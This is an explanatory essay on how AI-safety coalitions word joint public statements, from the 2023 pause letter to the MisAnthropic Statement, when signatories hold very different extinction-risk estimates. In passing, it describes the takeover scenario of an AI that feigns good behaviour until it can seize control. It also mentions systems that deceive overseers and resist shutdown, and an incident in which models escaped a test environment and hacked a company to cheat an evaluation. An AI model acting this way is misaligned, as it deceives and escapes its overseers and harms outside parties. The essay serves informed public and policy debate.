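# How AI safety coalitions handle divergent risk beliefs in joint public statements

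## What the signatories disagree about

People worried about artificial intelligence have issued many joint statements since 2023, including open letters and declarations, and the signatories often agree on little beyond the text they signed. Some think AI will almost certainly kill everyone if companies keep building it the way they do now, while others put the chance nearer one in ten. Some of their allies do not believe in the extinction risk at all and joined over concerns about jobs, data centres or the power of large companies.

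### What AI safety groups fear

Most of the organisers come from AI safety, a field of research and advocacy whose scope is disputed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the term should cover all research that aims to reduce harm from AI. They observe that people in the field often use it only for work on catastrophic harm from future systems, and treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. A neighbouring research community does that work, often under the name AI ethics. Organisers who want both communities to sign a statement therefore face a disagreement about scope before they start drafting.

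Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several kinds of catastrophe: people using AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, autonomous systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown, and a runaway process in which AI improves AI faster than anyone can follow. The feared end point of that process is superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

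The best-known AI risk scenario is takeover. In this scenario, someone builds a highly capable system whose goals do not quite match what its operator wanted. The system behaves well while people can still correct it. Since more power helps with almost any goal, it eventually tries to seize control, and by then nobody can stop it.

### What a joint statement is for

One use of a joint statement is to inform the public. Few readers can judge the technical case, but they can see who has signed. In November 2026, the day before the AI company Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, led a joint statement about the risks the company was taking. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center's newsletter, reports that this MisAnthropic Statement has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates.

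Joint statements are also addressed to experts. A researcher who privately fears the worst may keep quiet, thinking colleagues would find it odd. When the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in 2023, it explained that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a short text might help. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, writing that it "helps establish common knowledge". A belief is common knowledge when many people hold it and each knows that the others do too, so they can speak or act without fear of standing alone.

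The same text shows the third use, pressing governments. The employees asked the United States to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such a request has to be specific, and people who share a worry can still disagree about what to request.

### The range of risk estimates

A risk estimate, which insiders call p(doom), is the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. For years such numbers circulated mostly among researchers. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting an AI system's goals to match what people intend), replied in public that Coxon was right and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. *AISN #81* (Hiscott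 and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the days that followed. Hubinger was worried about future systems, and he rated the risk from existing models as low, according to a BBC News report excerpted by Arthur (2026).

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, put the risk far higher than Hubinger does. They argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like present methods will almost certainly kill everyone. A contributor to the essay collection *Imagining the Digital Future* (2026) thinks extinction "could be more likely than not". Several of the best-known people in AI give lower figures. Axios reports 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for things going "really, really badly", 10% to 20% from the Nobel laureate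 Geoffrey Hinton, and as much as 20% from Elon Musk. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told reporters that the chance of extinction was at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

It is tempting to line these numbers up on a single scale, but they measure different things. Amodei's figure covers bad outcomes that need not include extinction. Hubinger's has a ten-year window. The claim that Yudkowsky and Soares make is conditional, and leaves open how likely anyone is to build superintelligence in the first place. If we ignore other causes of extinction, and suppose that disaster would follow soon after the building, the two kinds of claim fit together like this:

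P(extinction this decade) = P(someone builds superintelligence this decade) × P(extinction, if someone builds it)

Suppose one person thinks there is a 12% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this decade and a 95% chance that it then kills everyone. A second person thinks there is a 95% chance that it is built and a 12% chance that it then kills everyone. Both put the overall risk at about 11%, so both would give the same answer to Hubinger's question as he does. But only the first accepts the claim that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. They would probably want different policies too, since the first expects to have some years to secure a ban and has little faith in safety research, while the second expects to have little time and has more reason to spend it on research.

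Surveys of AI researchers at large show less alarm, though how much less depends on the question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from people who had recently posted AI papers online. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at about 11%. Most respondents (87%) said AI's benefits were at least as large as its risks. The responses date from June and July 2024, which is a long time ago in this field, and fewer than one in twelve of the researchers invited started the questionnaire.

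In an older survey, from 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. This is consistent with the newer finding, because a probability estimate doesn't measure priority, and a researcher may give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fake news. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as forecasters and hides how unsure they are. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that four differently worded questions produced similar answers, three with a median of 5% and one with 10%.

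In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in the newest survey, which covered policy, favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Comparing this result with the 2024 answers wouldn't measure a change in opinion, because the questions differ and the samples may too. The result does suggest that support for a slowdown reaches well beyond safety campaigners.

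Others dismiss the risk, for different reasons. One respondent to O'Donovan and colleagues was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" but about people deploying much stupider AI for their own benefit. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects to the numbers, which in her view have no data behind them and distract from what is really going on. She has a point about the data, since there are no past cases of superintelligence to count, but that leaves a low estimate as poorly supported as a high one. Other critics, whom Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports without endorsing, think the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours them. That suspicion is natural when a company is weeks from selling shares, but it fits Coxon less well because he gave up his job.

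Sceptics of extinction risk differ in how likely they are to sign a coalition's statement. Someone who distrusts extinction forecasts but dislikes how companies use AI might sign a text about corporate power. The faction that *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) calls the Tech Right believes that AI will bring abundance and that regulation helps China, so it is unlikely to sign however the statement is worded.

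### Four separate disagreements

Signatories disagree about how likely disaster is, how soon it could come, how it would happen, and what anyone should do about it. People arguing about p(doom) tend to conflate these four questions.

A person's view of timing can change while the rest of their outlook stays the same. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Experts also differ on how fast events would move once they began. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts from 2023 and early 2024, David Krueger found it highly plausible that the world could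 pass from near-normality to superhuman systems running amok in under a month. Ajeya Cotra expected a transition of between several months and a couple of years, the longer end of which would give governments time to do a good deal that they could not do in a month.

The 17 interviewees disagreed about how AI would cause a catastrophe. Seven accepted the takeover story to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. Some pointed instead to instability, extreme inequality, or a gradual decay of human institutions in which people lose influence. One worried chiefly about the misuse of openly released models, while four stressed carelessness inside the big companies. These fears call for different rules, because limits on releasing a model do nothing to prevent a disaster that starts in the lab that trained it. The sample is small and lacks people who think catastrophe is nearly certain, since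 nobody from MIRI was available.

The field split openly over what to do in the autumn of 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, describe a debate between those who want to persuade developers to stop advancing AI and those who want the most responsible developers to stay in the lead. The first camp includes a contributor to Imagining the Digital Future who asks for an international ban on building more powerful systems. Several experts in *Big Picture AI Safety*, by contrast, considered campaigning for a pause one of the movement's mistakes.

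Coxon and Hubinger show that people can agree about the danger and still disagree about what to do. Hubinger endorsed Coxon's account of the danger and added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one (Fortune, 2026). Coxon concluded that he should leave the industry and that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop such systems. Hubinger stayed to work on the problem. He believes the company "is trying its best", according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

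People can also work together on AI safety without being equally worried about extinction. After winning a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026, Jacob Tsimerman immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety because he was very worried about extinction. He invited the mathematician Timothy Gowers to join the advisory panel of his new institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he was less concerned than Tsimerman but accepted because he did not know how worried he ought to be and the stakes were so high. He estimates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected saving would be over eight million lives. On that reasoning, it hardly matters whether the starting probability is 5% or 50%, which makes it possible for people who disagree about the odds to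 issue a joint statement.

### Frames and the radical flank

In 1988, the sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford divided framing into three tasks: diagnosing what is wrong and who or what causes it, proposing a remedy, and giving people a motive to act. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* offers a diagnosis, that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a remedy, a ban on superintelligence. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future gives a motive, that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct.

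A frame dispute is a disagreement within a movement over which frame to present in public. One such dispute is over the claim that superintelligence built with present methods is almost sure to kill everyone. The claim is part of the diagnosis, but it also affects the other two framing tasks. If it is true, remedies that would let companies keep building superintelligence, but more carefully, look pointless. People who put the risk at 10% may well favour those remedies.

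A movement's radical flank is the part whose aims, claims or tactics outsiders see as more extreme than the rest. The radical flank effect is the change this part causes in support for the movement's moderates. It is positive if support rises and negative if it falls.

Yudkowsky and Soares are on the flank because of what they assert, since publishing a book is not extreme. Being on the flank is also relative. Hubinger sounds moderate next to them but would probably sound radical to most of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed.

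A claim that doom is nearly certain could help or hurt the people who campaign on AI risk by changing their influence on what governments do or the breadth of their coalition, meaning how many kinds of people and organisations join and how widely their beliefs vary. A broader coalition does not necessarily have more influence. The claim might drive away half the possible signatories but still lead a legislature to take the other half seriously, while a statement that everyone can sign may contain demands so modest that no government has to change anything to meet them.

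## How the statements of 2023 to 2026 were worded

Six joint statements show how drafters have dealt with these disagreements. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, organised the pause letter of March 2023. Its signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence of 22 words, which it calls both the *Statement on AI Risk* and the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, although the pause letter's signatories had asked their companies to stop such training.

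The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed in October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also listed Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, among the supporters. In March 2026 the institute helped publish *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a much longer text. The coalition behind it wrote it in several workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI*. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) described the coalition as including conservatives, progressives, labour unions and faith groups.

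The other two texts date from later in 2026. YouTube creators lead the petition for Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, and the Center for AI Safety has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November.

| Text | Organiser | Demand | Signatories | How likely is disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | More than 30,000 in the end | No figure; asks whether we should risk losing control of civilisation |
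| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Make reducing the risk of extinction a global priority | More than 350 at launch | No figure; places the risk beside pandemics and nuclear war |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | 71,390 (26 July 2026) | No figure; "potential" extinction, in the preamble only |
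| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Future of Life Institute and allies | 33 principles, including a conditional ban on superintelligence | 908 people and 313 organisations (second half of 2026) | No figure and no mention of extinction |
| Team Human statement, 2026 | Team Human, with the Center for AI Safety | A global slowdown through international agreements | Open to the public; creators with over 300 million subscribers (4 October 2026) | No figure; AI is outpacing our ability to control it |
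| MisAnthropic Statement, November 2026 | Center for AI Safety | Reject Anthropic's "attempt to amass power" | 92 on 18 November, more than 1,000 later | No figure; cites Anthropic's own warnings |

### Leaving out the number

None of the six texts contains a probability of disaster. The extinction statement also leaves out nearly everything else that signatories dispute. Anyone who signs it accepts that AI poses some risk of extinction and that reducing this risk should be a global priority, but need not have a view on how soon extinction could come, how AI would cause it, or which laws would help.

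The Center kept the sentence short to make it "as broadly acceptable as possible", according to a news report on the site techyes. The preamble was more than twice as long as the statement, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out, but even it refers only to "some of advanced AI's most severe risks" and adds no forecast. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) could then announce philosophers, economists, physicists and pandemic scientists as signatories alongside the AI experts.

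An invented example shows what drafters gain and lose by this. Suppose a drafter asks ten people to sign a statement. Their estimates of the risk from building superintelligence with present methods are 1%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 40%, 60%, 90% and 99%. The drafter has three sentences to choose from, and each person will sign only a sentence they believe.

| Sentence | Lowest estimate that fits it | Who can sincerely sign | Signatures |
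|---|---|---|---|
| There is a real risk that superintelligence would kill everyone. | About 1% | Everyone | 10 |
| Superintelligence would probably kill everyone. | Just over 50% | The people at 60%, 90% and 99% | 3 |
| Superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. | About 95% | The person at 99% | 1 |

All ten people can sign the weakest sentence, including the person at 99%, who also believes much stronger claims. But a reader who sees the ten names learns only that nobody's estimate is below about 1%. The list would be the same if everyone were at 1% or everyone were at 99%, so the reader can't tell from it that the group's median estimate is 20% and its average is about 35%.

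How much that loss matters depends on the reader. Suppose a minister would support a burdensome treaty only if experts put the risk at 10% or more. Ten signatures under the weakest sentence don't settle the question for her. If the drafter instead wrote that the chance is "at least 10%", only seven people would sign, but the minister would learn what she needs to know. More generally, let N(t) be the number of people whose estimate is at least t. A sentence that requires an estimate of t can attract N(t) signatures, and N(t) never increases as t rises. The drafter should therefore look for the lowest t that would change the reader's mind, since a higher one can lose signatures without persuading the reader further.

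People read a phrase like "a real risk" differently, though the example assumes that everyone reads the sentences the same way. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may call it real because eight billion lives are at stake, and someone who puts it at 60% may call it real because it is likely to happen. Each signatory applies a different threshold, so even people who would reject any number the drafter might print can sign a vague sentence. The drafter would also have to define what a number measures before a careful person could sign.

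### Ranking the risk beside pandemics and nuclear war

The extinction statement gives no probability and instead conveys how serious the risk is by comparison, calling for AI to be a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Governments spend money on both without first agreeing on how probable they are. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 2% can accept the comparison, since few people who want governments to prepare for nuclear war think it will probably happen.

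The comparison also let the Center for AI Safety draw on the standing of experts in other fields. Its signatories included Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Christine Parthemore, who directs a centre on strategic weapons. Both can judge what it means to treat something as a danger on that level, though neither is an AI scientist.

The sentence implies less about the relative size of the risks than it seems to. "Alongside" puts AI on the list of global priorities without ranking it. A signatory could agree that governments should work on both AI and nuclear war and still think one danger far bigger than the other. However, the Center's press release was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about how large the risk is. People who saw only the headline would have credited the signatories with a stronger claim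 than the one they signed.

The ranking gives little guidance on policy either. Governments have dealt with nuclear weapons mainly through treaties, inspections and deterrence, and with pandemics through disease surveillance and vaccines. A signatory who wanted an international ban on advanced AI could take the nuclear case as a model, and a company head could read "mitigating the risk" as a reason to build the same systems more carefully. Both readings are fair, which largely explains how Sam Altman and Dario Amodei could sign a sentence about extinction while their companies went on training larger models.

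### Listing many harms

The extinction statement is a single sentence that centers on extinction, so people who do not believe in that risk could not honestly sign it. Most of the other texts mention extinction as one danger among many or do not mention it, which makes them easier for such people to sign.

The pause letter presented its concerns as questions about whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, or risk losing control of our civilisation. These questions did not commit signatories to any forecast. Someone who worried only about propaganda could answer no to the first, ignore the others, and still support the pause.

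The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement lists the harms in a preamble, above the sentence that people sign. The list begins with "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment", continues with losses of freedom, dignity and control, then national security risks, and ends with "even potential human extinction". The drafters wrote that the race to superintelligence "has raised concerns" about these harms, without saying whose. Signatories therefore have to accept the prohibition but do not have to share any particular concern. A trade unionist, an admiral and a bishop could each want the prohibition for a different reason on the list.

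Three creators who signed the Team Human petition give different reasons on Team Human's website. Joseph's Machines cites an incident in July 2026 in which AI models escaped their test environment and hacked a real company to cheat on an evaluation, and fears what more powerful systems might do. Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment and is also concerned about critical thinking and creativity. Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation. Only the first reason has much to do with losing control of AI, although the petition opens with the claim that AI is "moving faster than our ability to control it".

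One remedy may not address all the reasons collected this way. A global slowdown would probably reduce the growth in electricity use, which would partly address Nikole's worry. It would do much less about misinformation, because existing models can already produce it in any quantity. Someone who signed for Hoyos's reason might lose interest in a slowdown if a government offered strict rules on labelling AI content while letting development continue at full speed.

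*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* makes the list its main text instead of putting it in the preamble. Its 33 principles cover monopolies, children's exposure to chatbots, privacy, legal liability and addictive design, among other subjects. Only one concerns superintelligence. The word "extinction" does not appear, though one principle calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for systems that cause "catastrophic harm". The preamble warns against a "race to replace" people, first as creators, carers and companions, then in most jobs and decisions. Someone who fears extinction can read "replace" literally, while a parent or a union member can take it to mean replacing teachers or workers.

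Long lists of demands carry a risk that long lists of harms do not. A signatory needs only one reason to sign, but one principle they reject may be enough to stop them. Suppose a sympathetic reader has a 95% chance of accepting each principle, independently of the rest. The chance that this reader accepts all 33 is then

0.95^33 ≈ 0.18

or less than one in five. Real people's opinions hang together, so the true chance would be higher, but a drafter with 33 principles does have a problem here.

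The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* requires signatories to agree only with "the spirit" of its principles. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, distanced itself further from the details by publishing a supplement. The supplement supports the spirit of the declaration, affirms its five headings, and then sets out eight policies of the institute's own, on matters such as collective bargaining and copyright. It adds that nobody should concede that the adoption of AI is inevitable. It does not mention superintelligence, so it is unclear whether the unions want superintelligence prohibited.

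The "spirit" clause also makes it hard to say what anyone has agreed to, and some of the principles are severe. One rules out AI systems designed so that they can "autonomously self-improve". Taken literally, it is stricter than the conditional ban on superintelligence two principles above it, because it would apply to weaker systems and has no date or condition on which it would lapse. Mustafa Suleyman, who signed the 2023 extinction statement as chief executive of Inflection AI, is one of the four people named at the head of the declaration. He may well support that principle as written, but his signature alone does not show that he does.

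### Making a ban conditional

The superintelligence statement contains the boldest demand of the six, yet it has the most signatories. The wording helps to explain this. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that governments should lift only once there is both a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in".

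People with very different risk estimates can want this because they expect the conditions to have different effects. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone will expect no consensus on safety for decades, if ever, so for them the statement is close to a permanent ban. Someone who puts the risk at 5% may expect researchers to solve the remaining problems within a few years, which would make it a short delay with a safety test at the end. The two would argue fiercely over a permanent ban, but they do not need to settle that to sign the statement.

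Signatories' comments at the launch, collected in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), support this. Bengio discussed how to "safely advance toward superintelligence" and wants scientists to learn how to design systems that are incapable of harming people, so for him the prohibition can end. The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far" and said that it would by definition be a power we could neither understand nor control. If he is right about the definition, nobody can ever meet the first condition. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called it dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary", which suggests that a proof of safety would not satisfy him.

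The second condition, public consent, suits people like Moore and may have been written for them. Someone who thinks that superintelligence would be perfectly safe, but would make human work and effort pointless, has no safety reason to keep the ban but can support keeping it until the public consents. The condition also lets the organisers present the text as a democratic demand, so that people who distrust AI scientists as a class can support it too.

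In the superintelligence statement of October 2025, the first condition for lifting the ban is that scientists agree the work *will* be done safely. The declaration of March 2026 requires only that they agree it *can* be. Many researchers might come to believe that some careful group could build superintelligence safely, while expecting the companies in the race to cut corners. Their agreement would help to lift the ban under the declaration's wording, but not under the earlier wording. It is unclear whether the drafters intended the difference, and few signatories are likely to have noticed it.

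### Leaving terms undefined

A conditional ban needs somebody to decide when the conditions are met, and neither text says who that is. The drafters did not say what share of scientists makes a broad consensus, whether the scientists must work on AI, or whether a poll would count as evidence of public buy-in. People who disagree about the risk can therefore both appeal to the word "consensus". A signatory who cares most about progress might cite the median estimate of 5% in the AI Impacts survey as evidence that the field already thinks disaster unlikely. Others would reply that nobody calls an aeroplane safe when half the engineers give it at least a 5% chance of crashing.

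Superintelligence, which the statement would prohibit, is also defined inconsistently. The statement's preamble defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The launch announcement uses "most" instead, and Bloomberg Government described it as AI "vastly more capable than humans". A system that beat every human at 70% of cognitive tasks but failed badly at the rest would be superintelligence under the announcement's definition but not under the preamble's. This difference could determine whether the prohibition starts to bind a company this year or several years from now.

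Some signatories seem to have had something else in mind. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, in a comment Hardin quotes, complained of AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads", and said this is what big technology companies mean by building superintelligence. He may be right about the companies' motives, but such a system need not outperform people at most things, so a ban on superintelligence as the preamble defines it would leave it on the market.

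Supporters did not agree on what to call the demand. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures. In the same announcement, Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said that experts want to ban superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported the launch under a heading about a "Superintelligence Moratorium", and called the signatories, who by then numbered over 50,000, the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) emphasized "for now" in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. All four descriptions are defensible, since a prohibition that can be lifted can look like a ban or like a safety rule, depending on how soon one expects it to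 be lifted. However, the statement does use the word "prohibition", and Russell's description is the softest of the four.

The creators' petition is vaguer still. Its signatories call for "a global slowdown" without saying what should slow down, how much, or for how long. Further down the page, Team Human, the organiser, proposes that governments track and guard the specialised chips used for advanced AI, that the United States and China agree to slow down together, and that a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they do. Team Human also joins the call there for a ban on building smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree that it is safe and the public consents.

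A slowdown is different from a prohibition, though. Companies that took twice as long over each new model would have slowed down but could still reach superintelligence. Someone who reads only the two sentences and signs has supported the slowdown, but it is doubtful whether they have also supported the prohibition. A lawmaker who receives their signature will not know which of the two they had in mind.

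Drafters have a good reason to leave some terms undefined. To define every term, they would have to settle questions on which the experts themselves are split, and a short public statement is a poor place to do that. But when a government takes an interest and asks for details, the coalition has to have the argument that the wording let it postpone.

### Agreeing on an opponent

*The MisAnthropic Statement* goes furthest in avoiding disagreement about risk, because its signatories do not have to think that AI is dangerous. Its three sentences are all about Anthropic. In the first, the signatories say that the company warns of self-improving AI that "could concentrate power and escape human control", yet is racing to build it. In the second, they accuse it of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving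 regulation. In the third, they conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and say that people must reject its attempt to amass power.

The signatories hold very different views of AI risk. They include Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has put the chance of doom above 99%. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, also signed, though he has for years dismissed fears of an AI takeover as confusing intelligence with the wish for power. So did Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement of people who want AI built as fast as possible, under the name Beff Jezos. Other signatories include the founder of the protest group PauseAI, several advocates of open-source software, and Rumman Chowdhury, who is best known for work on AI ethics.

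The statement's website showed 92 names on the first day, and about 430 people had signed by the following evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026). The Center for AI Safety's newsletter later put the number at more than 1,000. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said the people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything", as quoted in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (Constantin, 2026). That article names the Center as the organiser, and the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the Center. In its own announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center wrote more modestly that it had "joined" a rare coalition, which was more useful wording for a statement whose appeal rests on the variety of its signatories.

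Both Yampolskiy and Pinker could sign the first sentence because it attributes the forecast to Anthropic. A signatory asserts only that the company has issued a warning and is acting contrary to it. Someone who believes the warning can call the company reckless, while someone who thinks it false or exaggerated can call the company insincere. In the invented example, an eleventh person with a risk estimate of zero could sign this sentence but none of the example's three sentences. In 2025, Russell had similarly described superintelligence as a technology that has a significant chance of causing extinction "according to its developers".

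The complaint about lobbying is worded just as broadly. The drafters wrote "self-serving regulation", which can fit two nearly opposite complaints. Constantin reports that the Center accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Many accelerationists and open-source developers object instead that big AI companies ask for heavy regulation because smaller rivals could not afford to comply with it.

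This wording leaves the statement with little content on policy. The signatories of the other five texts ask governments or companies to do something, even if it is only to treat a risk as a priority. The signatories of this one say that "we must reject" an attempt to amass power, which a reader could do by not buying the shares, refusing a job at the company, supporting a law or just disapproving. They do make strong claims about Anthropic's conduct, and few joint statements accuse a named company of recklessness in the week of its stock market launch. But they say almost nothing in their own voice about what AI will do.

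By accusing Anthropic, the Center also ruled out some earlier allies. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, both signed the extinction statement in 2023. So did Hendrycks, the law professor Laurence Tribe, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Musk's company xAI. These last four have now signed against Anthropic. The 2023 coalition included the companies and their critics, but not people who thought the extinction risk was nonsense. In 2026 the Center could bring in some of those people but lost the leaders of the company it was accusing, so the second coalition was not simply broader than the first.

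Anthropic had answered much the same charge two months earlier, when Jacob Coxon resigned. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and to its responsible scaling policy, a set of rules for when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. The Center says that Anthropic weakened this policy in February 2026 by dropping its commitments to pause whether or not competitors did. Anthropic's defence would be stronger if it explained why the policy still deserves trust without those commitments.

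The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ in its summer 2026 index of AI developers' safety, the highest overall grade of any company it assessed, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chair and president, nevertheless signed a statement that singles Anthropic out. The two positions are compatible, because a C+ is not a good grade and Anthropic got a D+ on existential safety, the same as OpenAI. The drafters also explained their choice in the preamble, where they wrote that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". Still, if a company that talks openly about danger is criticised more than rivals who keep quiet, other companies may decide to keep quiet too, and campaigners would lose a source of warnings that they constantly quote.

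A day after the launch, Soares, writing as So8res (2026), made his own case against the company in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He notes that leaders of AI companies acknowledge a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, but carry on because they think they cannot stop the race and can at least run it more safely than their competitors. Soares admits that he is not confident whether this is moral, but he is confident that anyone who sets out to build superintelligence has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He thinks Anthropic is failing in that duty.

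His argument depends on superintelligence being as dangerous as the companies' leaders have said, because otherwise there are no dire circumstances for Anthropic to change. Verdon almost certainly signed for a different reason, since he would like the race to go faster. The two men could agree that Anthropic should not win the race, but they would give opposite answers to a legislator who asked whether to stop it.

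## The case for stating the strongest claim

Nate Soares signed the MisAnthropic Statement alongside people who think the extinction risk is nonsense. He has also argued for years that anyone who expects AI to kill everyone should say so plainly, to the public and to politicians. His organisation, MIRI, has made this its policy. In its *2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI (2024) announced that it wants to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. It wants the halt to last only until people know how to build smarter-than-human systems safely, because it thinks it would be tragic if humanity never built them.

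Kelsey Piper's review in The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025), identifies three explicit premises in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The first is that a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to. The second is that it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, because companies train their systems instead of designing them by hand and cannot reliably choose what a system ends up wanting. The third is that all existing plans for preventing this are doomed. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people will get only one real attempt, with no chance to learn from a failure.

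Someone who accepts all this must still decide how much of it to say in front of allies and lawmakers. Those who favour saying all of it have several arguments, some much better than others.

### Honesty

Several people had advised Gretta Duleba, who wrote the strategy as MIRI's communications manager, to be more diplomatic and avoid losing credibility by being weird. She decided against it, writing, "We are simply telling the truth as we know it." She added that many people at other organisations agree with MIRI in private but give the public a watered-down version.

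In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians with nuclear material. The official had much bigger worries, replying that superintelligence might wipe us off the map and that this could start in as little as three years. The guests had been shielding the official from a view the official already held. This is only one dinner, and Soares says he can't share the details of others.

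One objection is that honesty forbids lying but does not require people to volunteer everything they think. Someone who puts the risk at 99% isn't lying when they sign a sentence about "a real risk". Soares would probably agree, since he signs such texts himself. He criticizes people who never state their real worry anywhere. Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, has passed on a clarification from Soares that the advice is about content and has almost nothing to do with manners. A campaigner can tell a senator what they believe, add that the senator need not agree, and offer to work together where their interests overlap.

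The argument from honesty applies only to people who believe the strong claim. A claim is bold if it goes far beyond what the audience is used to hearing, and exaggerated if it goes beyond what the speaker believes. Saying that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone is bold but sincere if the speaker puts the probability at 95%. A speaker who puts it at 20% and says the same thing to get attention is exaggerating, and honesty is then a reason not to say it.

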